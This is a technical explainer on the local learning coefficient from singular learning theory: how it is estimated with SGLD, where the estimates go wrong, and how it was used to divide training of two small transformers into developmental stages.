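# Local learning coefficient estimates and developmental stages in transformer training

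## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much room there is to change a trained neural network's parameters without raising its loss. The parameters are the adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine what the network computes. The loss measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data, and training lowers it in many small steps. A low LLC means that many small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged. The LLC comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Researchers estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at successive steps of training, and study how the estimate changes.

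Much of the interest in the local learning coefficient comes from AI safety. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, argue that most of the risk comes from sudden, undesired changes to a model's values, capabilities or behavior. Researchers can't write tests in advance for changes they haven't foreseen. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* describes the hope of detecting such changes during training, predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge, and intervening early.

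In-context learning is the ability to use earlier text in the input to make better predictions without changing the parameters. It is a familiar example of an ability that appears partway through training. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, it depends partly on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers can track those heads with scores designed for the purpose because they already know what the heads do. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative that doesn't require such knowledge, though someone still has to work out what changed in the model when the LLC is used to detect a change.

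### Volume near a minimum

Picture the loss as a landscape over the space of parameters, and let w₀ be a point at the bottom of a basin. The loss here is the population loss L, the average over the whole distribution of data and not just the training sample. Draw a ball around w₀ small enough that no point inside has lower loss. Then choose a tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of all points in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the bottom. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, as the exponent that sets how fast this volume shrinks with the tolerance:

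V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. In the simplest cases m = 1 and the logarithm drops out. Each halving of the tolerance then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits.

For the two-parameter loss L = w₁² + w₂², the points with L ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁² + w₂⁴, substituting w₁ = ε^(1/2) u and w₂ = ε^(1/4) v turns the condition L ≤ ε into u² + v⁴ ≤ 1, which describes a region that doesn't depend on ε. The original area is that region's area times ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. The quadratic parameter contributes 1/2 and the quartic one 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss contributes 0, because its range still spans the ball as ε shrinks.

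For the product w₁²w₂⁴, the region with loss below ε is a cross around both axes. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, then for a given w₂, |w₁| can be at most √ε/w₂² or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Factor by which the volume shrinks when ε falls 10,000-fold |
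|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10,000 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 1,000 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 1/2 | 100 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 100 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | about 10 |

When the loss curves upward quadratically in every direction, each of the d parameters contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2 regardless of how steep the loss is. If L = ½ Σ μᵢwᵢ², where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/μᵢ). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of the μᵢ, so the curvatures affect only the constant c. Multiplying one curvature by 100 cuts the volume tenfold at every tolerance but does not change the exponent. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the "broadness" of a basin.

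The curvatures μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Flatness measures based on the Hessian are common in machine learning, but they don't capture some differences that the LLC does. For example, the Hessian at the origin is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, although the LLC of the first is twice that of the second. Hessian-based measures also change when the same network is written in different coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which again affects only c.

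### Why neural networks need this

For regular models, λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix (for a model that fits the truth exactly, the Hessian of the population loss) is positive definite. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. The smallest two-layer linear network, with output w₂w₁x, shows why. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², so every point on either axis is a perfect solution. At the origin, λ is 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1, and m is 2, so the logarithm in the volume formula also matters.

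This slack is usually called degeneracy, and a lower LLC means more of it. Since λ never exceeds d/2, 2λ can be read as an effective number of parameters, or λ as a measure of complexity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simplicity in SLT as a smaller λ rather than a smaller parameter count. However, the LLC describes how easily a particular model can represent a function, which may or may not track how simple the function is in any everyday sense. For example, Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model's squared error grows only as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. The identity has an LLC of 1/2, so the random table is simpler by this measure.

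### From the free energy to an estimator

Exact values are scarce. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, and a transformer has millions. The practical route goes through Bayesian learning, where the learner does not pick one setting of the parameters but spreads probability over all of them. After n training examples, the weight on a setting w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ the average loss on those examples. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so a region with low free energy holds a large share of the probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its size for large n:

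F ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n

The volume law shows where the second term comes from. With n examples, the exponential gives almost no weight to parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is c n^(−λ) when m = 1. Taking minus the logarithm gives both terms, nLₙ(w₀) and λ log n, plus a constant, −log c, that becomes negligible as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978. The result is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly apply to the gradient descent that trains real networks, as *Math for AI safety* also points out.

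Rearranged, the formula reads λ ≈ (F − nLₙ(w₀)) / log n. This is no help by itself, because F involves an integral over every parameter in the network. Lau and colleagues get round the integral with a theorem from Watanabe. Temper the distribution by replacing exp(−nLₙ(w)) with exp(−nβLₙ(w)), where β is called the inverse temperature. A small β flattens the distribution, so that poorer parameters get more weight. Watanabe proved that when β = 1/log n, the average of nLₙ(w) over the tempered distribution matches F in both leading terms. Put that average in place of F, and the estimator follows:

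λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀))

A shorter argument also shows why an average loss should reveal a volume exponent. By the volume law with m = 1, the amount of parameter space at height t above the minimum is proportional to t^(λ−1). The tempered distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβt). The average of t under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. The estimator therefore perturbs the parameters with a known strength and measures how much the loss rises. Where the loss is very degenerate, most perturbations barely raise it, so the estimate is low.

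The definition considers only a ball around w₀, which is awkward to enforce in a sampler. To keep the estimate local, Lau and colleagues instead multiply the distribution by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²). This factor acts like a spring that pulls every sample back toward the checkpoint, with stiffness γ, the localization strength. They conjecture that the coefficient obtained this way equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they do not prove this or specify the conditions.

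### The algorithm

Lau and colleagues sample from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at each step.

1. Load the checkpoint w₀ and start the sampler there.
2. Draw a small batch of data, and compute its loss and the gradient of that loss at the current parameters w.
3. Change w by (η/2)[−nβ × gradient + γ(w₀ − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η in every parameter, where η is the step size. The first term pushes downhill, the second pulls back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the sampler wandering.
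4. Record the batch loss and repeat, typically for hundreds or thousands of steps. Discard an initial stretch, the burn-in, if the loss is still climbing from its starting value.
5. Average the recorded losses, usually over several independent chains of steps. Subtract the loss at w₀ and multiply by nβ.

For a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100, η = 0.001, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. Estimating the coefficient at all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on one A100 GPU. For their second model, a small transformer that learns linear regression, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3. They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint so that each estimate used the same noise, which makes the curve over training smoother.

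An nβ of 21.7 is far below the roughly 72,000 that the theoretical choice β = 1/log n would give with a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues instead set nβ to m/log m for the language model, where m now stands for the batch size of 100. They do this for a practical reason. As n grows, the step size has to shrink to keep the updates stable. The gradient term then overwhelms the noise, and the sampler needs bigger batches and longer chains to explore at all. Sampling at a higher temperature avoids this problem but has a drawback, which the quadratic example below shows.

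Three things commonly go wrong, and Hoogland and colleagues tie each to a setting. If the gradient term is too large, because the step size or nβ is too high, the updates become numerically unstable and the estimate diverges. If the step size is too small, the chain ends before the estimate has leveled off. This second failure is the easier one to miss, since it produces a plausible number that is too low; Lau and colleagues caution that even a slow upward slope in the loss can hide a serious underestimate. The third failure is a negative estimate, which no true LLC can be. It happens when γ is too small and the chain escapes to a region of lower loss than the one where it started. (A checkpoint that is not at a minimum, as most are not in mid-training, invites the same problem.)

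A stiffer spring (a larger γ) may correct a negative estimate, but if the spring is too stiff, it overwhelms the gradient and the samples reflect the spring more than the loss. When sampling goes wrong, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 (well below the 100 used for the language model), lowering the step size and lengthening the chain. To choose the step size, they compute how often a sampler that rejects inaccurate steps would accept the moves, and aim for 90 to 95 percent.

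Good settings also do not carry over reliably from one network to another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after calibration, and 157 ± 57 for the same network with a fixed configuration taken from elsewhere. For a single dead unit, the estimate was negative, and no setting fixed it.

Newer work mostly keeps the estimator and changes the sampler. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned form of SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers and found one of this type the most accurate. They also stress that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence rely on assumptions that degenerate landscapes probably violate. The evidence for the method is empirical and comes mainly from deep linear networks, where exact values are known and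 the estimates come close to them.

### An estimate that differs from the theory

Even a sampler that works perfectly may not return the theoretical LLC, because its estimate also depends on nβ and γ. A hand calculation with a quadratic loss shows this. The numbers here come from that calculation, not from measurements in any of the papers.

Take one direction x with loss ½μx², where μ is the curvature. The sampler's distribution in that direction is proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)x²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average loss is half of μ times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

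½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

In theory the contribution is 1/2 for every positive μ, but the formula approaches 1/2 only when nβμ is much larger than γ. The table compares the language-model settings with those that Lau and colleagues used on their larger deep linear networks, where n was a million and γ was 1.

| Curvature μ | nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 | nβ ≈ 72,000, γ = 1 | Theoretical LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
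| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

At the language-model settings, a direction with curvature 1 contributes less than a fifth of its theoretical value to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes almost nothing. A direction contributes half its theoretical value when its curvature μ equals γ/nβ, or about 4.6. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, which λ ignores. If a thousand directions sharpened from curvature 1 to curvature 100 during training, the estimate would climb from about 89 to 478 while the true LLC stayed at 500. Real losses are not quadratic, and this example does not establish that any published curve rose for this reason. But a rise in the estimate is not enough by itself to tell lost degeneracy from sharper curvature.

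Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives a more general formula that allows for a slope at the checkpoint and reduces to the one above when the slope is zero. Cai concludes that the width of the neighborhood, which γ controls, is part of the definition of the quantity being measured, and that researchers should report it and repeat the measurement at several widths.

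Hoogland and van Wingerden mainly want the estimates to rank models correctly, not to match λ exactly. The quadratic case shows that even the ranking can be wrong. At the language-model settings, a network with 100 directions of curvature 100 has a true LLC of 50 and gets an estimate of about 48, while one with 200 directions of curvature 1 has a true LLC of 100 and gets an estimate of about 18.

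## How did the estimates divide two training runs into stages?

To divide a training run into stages, researchers need to know where the curve of the LLC estimate goes flat as a single network trains. This works even if the estimate has the wrong value or ranks two different networks incorrectly. Hoogland and colleagues tried it on two small transformers, in a paper whose final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They picked settings in which earlier work had found in-context learning, so they knew some of the changes to look for.

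### The two models

The first model predicts the next token in ordinary text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and omits the feed-forward layers that most transformers place between attention layers. About three quarters of its 3,355,016 parameters translate tokens into internal vectors and back. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in total. They cut the vocabulary to 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the tokenizer's usual size, and suspect that this made the first plateau in their results more prominent.

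The second model has 51,717 parameters and does linear regression. Each training sequence has its own task, a random list of four numbers, t. The model gets up to eight examples, each made of an input x (also four numbers) and an output y, the weighted sum t·x plus noise. It has to predict each y from x and the earlier pairs. Because t is different in every sequence, the model can't store it in its parameters and has to infer it from the examples, which makes this a clean test of in-context learning. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step.

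The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was constant for the language model. For the regression model, it rose until step 250,000 and then fell. No stage boundary lies near that step, so the learning rate schedule does not obviously explain the boundaries.

### From a curve to boundaries

The procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, with the same random seed each time.
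2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values and so averages out much of the noise.
3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step. Both the loss and the LLC estimate change more slowly as training goes on, and the logarithm compensates for this.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero and the curve switches between rising and falling.
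5. Mark a boundary also where the slope comes close to zero without changing sign. The size of the slope has to be at a local minimum there and below a chosen tolerance.

Once the researchers choose the settings, the division into stages is automatic. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether they measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm.

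The spacing between checkpoints limits how short a detectable stage can be. The researchers saved the language model every 10 steps but did most of their analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart, which leaves about nine checkpoints in the language model's first stage. For the regression model, they used 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 logarithmically to cover the early steps more densely. Too much smoothing similarly removes brief dips from the curve, while too little makes noise look like stage boundaries.

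The tolerance matters only where the curve keeps going in the same direction on both sides of a boundary, as it does at four of the eight boundaries in the two runs. In the February 2024 version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues tried a looser tolerance on the regression model and got four more candidate boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. This increased the number of stages from five to nine, so the number depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

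The time scale also matters only for these near-zero slopes. By the chain rule, the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same steps, and a peak or trough stays at the same step on either scale. A boundary at a slowdown, where the slope is small but not zero, moves or disappears. Suppose a rising estimate has a slope against t proportional to (t − 1,000)² + 250,000. This slope is smallest at step 1,000, but the slope against log t has its local minimum at about step 833, so the boundary moves about 167 steps earlier. If the constant were 350,000, the slope against log t would have no local minimum, and the boundary would disappear.

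### The ten stages

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which tokens tend to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
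| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to do regression from the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; layer-normalization weights collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

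LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression. The two models' losses are not comparable because the LM loss is a cross-entropy (a measure based on the probability given to the correct token) and the LR loss is a squared error.

The estimate switches direction at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and at steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. The other four boundaries are slowdowns. Between its two turning points, the language model's estimate falls by only about 3 percent of its earlier rise, whereas during LR3 and LR4 the regression model's estimate loses about a third of its earlier gain.

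### What the language model learned

In LM1 the model learned bigrams, or pairs of neighboring tokens. A model that knows only bigrams predicts the next token from the current one alone. To test for this, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and these frequencies. The cross-entropy reached its minimum around the end of the stage, about 0.3 nats (0.4 bits) above the lowest possible value. After that, the model moved away from pure bigram prediction as it began to use more of the text.

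The network could do so because it had started to use position. The positional embedding is a set of learned vectors that encode each token's place in the sequence. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero and measured the loss again. This made almost no difference until the boundary at step 900, after which it made the loss visibly worse. The vectors also became more orderly. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94 percent of their variation, so they lay roughly along a line, which makes it easier for an attention head to find the last few tokens.

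Once the model could use position, it could learn n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. To compile 1,000 common n-grams of each length they tested, Hoogland and colleagues took entries from the full GPT-2 vocabulary and split them with their own smaller one. A word that is one token in GPT-2's vocabulary may be three or four in theirs. They compared the model's loss on the last token of these n-grams with its average loss at the same position in ordinary text, because a model that is improving at everything will also improve at n-grams. In LM2, the common n-grams improved much faster than the average.

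LM3 and LM4 are about the induction circuit, a mechanism that Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. It continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. Suppose a story mentions Mr. Dursley, a name the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" comes up again, a model with an induction circuit will give "urs" a higher probability, even if the name was rare in training. The circuit needs attention heads in two layers:

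1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in the first layer looks one token back and records that the token before was "D".
2. At the second "D", an induction head in the second layer searches the earlier text for a position with that record. It finds "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

The second head reads what the first one wrote, which is why the circuit takes two layers.

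Hoogland and colleagues tracked the first half of the circuit by feeding the model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token just before the current one. Two first-layer heads began to score higher in LM3. For the second half, they built random sequences in which one token appeared twice and measured how much attention each head paid from the second appearance to the first. The scores of two second-layer heads began to rise in LM4. Because the tokens were random, the heads could not rely on familiar phrases.

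In-context learning improved in the same stage, LM4. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 100,000 validation texts. The score became more negative during this stage, which means that the model gained more from longer context.

These stages mark when a head's behavior becomes measurable, which can be well after the head starts to change. Near the start of LM2, the two future induction heads began reading from the part of the internal vector that first-layer heads write to, thousands of steps before either kind of head showed its typical attention pattern. Anyone who wants to detect a new ability as it begins to form would have to look earlier than the boundary before LM4.

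LM5 lasts 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the post that accompanied the 2024 version, labels the stage "final convergence". That name fits poorly because the loss fell by 0.34 in LM5, nearly twice as much as in LM3. The model was still learning something, but none of the measurements showed what it was.

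### What the regression model learned

The regression model also began with a rule that ignores context. The hidden numbers t average zero across tasks, so without any examples the best prediction for y is zero. During LR1 the model's predictions shrank toward zero. Slightly after the stage ended, their average square reached a minimum of about 0.1, which is less than the variance of the data's noise, 0.125.

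In LR2 the model learned to use the examples. Hoogland and colleagues measured this by subtracting its loss on the first example from its loss on the last, and the difference became strongly negative. Several attention heads also settled into distinct patterns. Most of the run's fall in loss and the largest rise in the LLC estimate happened during this stage.

The loss hardly changed during LR3 and LR4. But when Hoogland and colleagues tested the model on inputs drawn from a wider distribution than the one it had trained on, they found that it kept getting better on typical inputs and got worse on inputs larger than those normally found in training. An ordinary loss curve can't show this because such large inputs are too rare to affect the average.

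The internal change was in layer normalization, an operation that rescales the network's internal vector and then multiplies each of its 64 coordinates by a learned weight. If a weight is zero, the next part of the network receives no information from that coordinate. In LR3, many of these weights went rapidly to zero in the normalization before the unembedding, the final step that turns the internal vector into a prediction. Many of the unembedding's weights went to zero at the same time, so the prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates. In LR4, normalization weights in earlier layers also went to zero, especially before the first attention layer, though a smaller share of the weights there was affected.

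This is consistent with a fall in the LLC estimate, because parameters are left free to vary when the model no longer uses a coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that it explains the whole fall.

They also found nothing significant in LR5, where it is less clear that there was anything to find. The loss fell by only 0.029, and the LLC estimate rose by 3.56. Repeating the estimates with different sampler seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2 on average over training. Using the same seed at every checkpoint should cancel some of this noise in the difference between two estimates, but a rise this small is weak evidence that the network changed.

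### How firm are the boundaries?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that the evidence that LLC changes coincide with known developments is largely retrospective. This matters for the language model because researchers already knew about bigrams and induction heads and could measure them, and a quantity that drifts throughout training can be matched with almost any boundary. Sharper coincidences are more convincing, such as the one at step 900, when the bigram measure reached its minimum and the positional embedding began to matter, since neither measurement uses the LLC.

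Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds in each setting. The boundaries moved somewhat, but the stages came in the same order. The main difference was that the procedure split the last stage into smaller ones in three of the five language model runs. The LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers drew no conclusions from these extra stages.

Like the two-layer model, a one-layer language model reached its bigram minimum at step 900, then began to use position and improved on the same n-grams. But its LLC estimate had an additional boundary at about step 400 and fell from then until step 900, while the two-layer model's estimate rose until step 900. A boundary may therefore indicate when to look for a change in behavior, but we can't tell what the model has learned from whether the estimate rose or fell beforehand.

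Simpler measurements can reveal some of the boundaries. In the regression model, the loss already shows the ends of LR1 and LR2, so the LLC estimate adds two more boundaries. The language model's boundaries are harder to see in its loss, which falls without clear plateaus.

Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC estimate with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues), which both measure curvature. In the regression model, both rose with the LLC estimate early in LR2 but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimate kept rising for another 20,000 steps. The researchers concluded in the 2025 version that the Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries. They had counted two misses in the 2024 version, so deciding what qualifies as a match involves some judgment. By either count, the LLC estimate did not simply follow the curvature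 measures, although curvature can affect the estimate at finite sampler settings.

### Essential dynamics

The February 2024 version also used a second method to find stages, called essential dynamics, which researchers developed in the 1990s to study how proteins move. It tracks the model's outputs and does not use the loss landscape. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, and treated each checkpoint's outputs as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the points vary most. The checkpoints trace a curve when plotted along those directions, and the researchers looked for places where it bent as though circling a fixed point.

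A random walk also produces smooth loops when plotted this way, so Hoogland and colleagues counted such a bend only if it appeared at the same step, and around the same point, in every pair of the leading directions. They called the point at the center of the bend a "form".

The language model had two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, shortly after the ends of LM2 and LM4. At the first, the model's outputs favored tokens that start a new word. At the second, the outputs had extreme values on repeated patterns of the kind an induction circuit completes. No form appeared near the other two boundaries.

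The match was looser for the regression model. Its forms were at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The first three were taken as support for the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. The fourth was in the middle of LR4, where the main procedure had found no boundary.

Hoogland and colleagues removed this material from the later versions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) develops it into joint trajectory principal component analysis, which places the training curves of several regression transformers in a shared space so researchers can compare them directly.

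## Do changes in the estimate mark phase transitions?

People often call any rapid change during training a phase transition, but in SLT the term means that most of a Bayesian learner's posterior probability moves from one region of parameters to another as the data increase. Hoogland and colleagues chose plateaus in the estimate as stage boundaries by analogy with these transitions. SLT explains when the transitions happen in Bayesian learning, but no one has shown that the stages of a transformer's training are phase transitions in this sense.

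### When the posterior switches

Take two regions of parameters, A and B. The best parameters in B have a loss that is lower by ΔL, but an LLC that is higher by Δλ. By Watanabe's formula, the free energy of each region is about nL + λ log n, and the region with the lower free energy holds more of the probability. B therefore overtakes A when

n·ΔL > Δλ·log n

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only in proportion to log n, so the more accurate region wins once there are enough examples. Before that, the simpler region can win despite its higher loss. If ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the switch comes when n/log n = 500, or at about 4,170 examples.

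| Examples (n) | n·ΔL | Δλ·log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

The switch is abrupt because the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on how much weight the prior gives each region. If the prior gives A about 150 times as much weight as B, the switch here moves to about 4,730 examples.

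### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network small enough to analyze by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It assigns each input an arrow in the plane, and in many of its possible solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher by 3/2 because the sixth arrow determines three parameters that were free in the pentagon (two coordinates and a bias), and each contributes 1/2.

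The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

They then trained the network with gradient descent. The loss plateaued at values that matched the known solutions, and when it dropped from one to the next, the LLC estimate rose. But they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the switch they had just confirmed in the posterior. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a barrier of high loss can stop it from reaching a distant region even when the posterior can shift its weight there.

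Chen and colleagues therefore propose that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions, though the converse need not hold. Their analysis supports this "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

In an informal 2026 test, the same kind of toy network behaved less orderly. Only about a quarter of 20 runs that differed only in random seed had a clean plateau followed by a jump in the number of dimensions the network used. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. With less sparse inputs, the network kept two features and had no transition, yet the estimate drifted about three times as much over training as in the usual setting.

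This network is not a transformer, and Hoogland and colleagues don't use total drift to place their stage boundaries. Their two transformers also went through the stages in the same order with every seed. Still, the test is good evidence that a large change in the estimate doesn't by itself mean a network has formed a new structure.

### From the posterior to a training run

In the theory, n is the number of examples, and the posterior at each n is a distribution over all possible parameter settings, whereas a training run updates a single setting step by step. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus because they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in the toy autoencoder, with brief pauses when the posterior would be concentrated around one minimum.

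The stage in which induction heads form takes up 8,500 of the language model's 50,000 steps, and one of the regression model's stages lasts 194,000 steps. *Math for AI safety* describes the estimated LLC as jumping at discrete moments during training, which doesn't fit these two runs well.

If free energy also governed gradient descent, the size of a change in free energy might predict how long a transition takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested this on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), 168 grokked. The change in free energy explained little of the variation in how long grokking took. In a second experiment with 60 toy autoencoders, the fitted line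 sloped up or down depending on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

Another problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway, partly because it gave reliable results throughout training in the toy autoencoder. They report that their own estimates are stable if the localization strength γ is high enough.

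Suppose we add a slope to the earlier quadratic example, so that the loss in one direction is gx + ½μx², where g is the slope at the checkpoint. The sampler then drifts downhill, which lowers the average loss and so the estimate. At the language-model settings (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100) and with a curvature μ of 1, the slope subtracts about 3.5g² from the estimate. A gradient of length 1 would therefore lower the estimate by about 3.5, more than twice the fall of 1.57 in LM3. This calculation doesn't use a measured gradient from LM3, but it shows that a small fall in the estimate could come from a change in slope with no change in degeneracy.

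### Why does the estimate sometimes fall?

In the standard account, a learner moves to a region with lower loss and higher LLC. That fits the early stages of both transformers, but in LM3, LR3 and LR4 the estimated LLC fell along with the loss. Based on the formula's two main terms, a region where both are lower is favored at every sample size n. The formula therefore gives no critical sample size for these stages and doesn't explain why the learner was in another region first. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

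The smaller terms could explain a fall in the LLC. Suppose regions A and B have the same loss, but B's LLC is lower by 5 and the prior gives B e³⁰ times less weight. The posterior then shifts from A to B when 5 log n = 30, at about 400 examples, and the LLC falls. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* mentions this possibility for grokking but does not test it.

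The main experiment in that paper examines a rise in the estimated LLC. The researchers trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed list of tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks on the list, the networks first approached a general method that works for any task, then moved toward memorizing the list. Memorizing gave a lower loss, and its estimated LLC grew with the number of tasks until it exceeded that of the general method, roughly as the theory predicts. With 362 or more tasks, the networks stayed with the general method to the end of training, although in theory they should eventually leave it.

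None of this explains LR3 and LR4, because the regression model in the main experiment got a new task in every sequence and so had no list of tasks to memorize.

Grokking gives a clearer case of a falling LLC. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data climbed, while accuracy on the training data hardly changed. The training set stayed the same size throughout, so growth in n can't explain the timing. Cullen and colleagues therefore use SLT to say which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and treat the timing as a separate question about gradient descent. The Hessian trace followed nearly the same path until grokking was over, so the LLC added little as a signal of the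 transition in this experiment.

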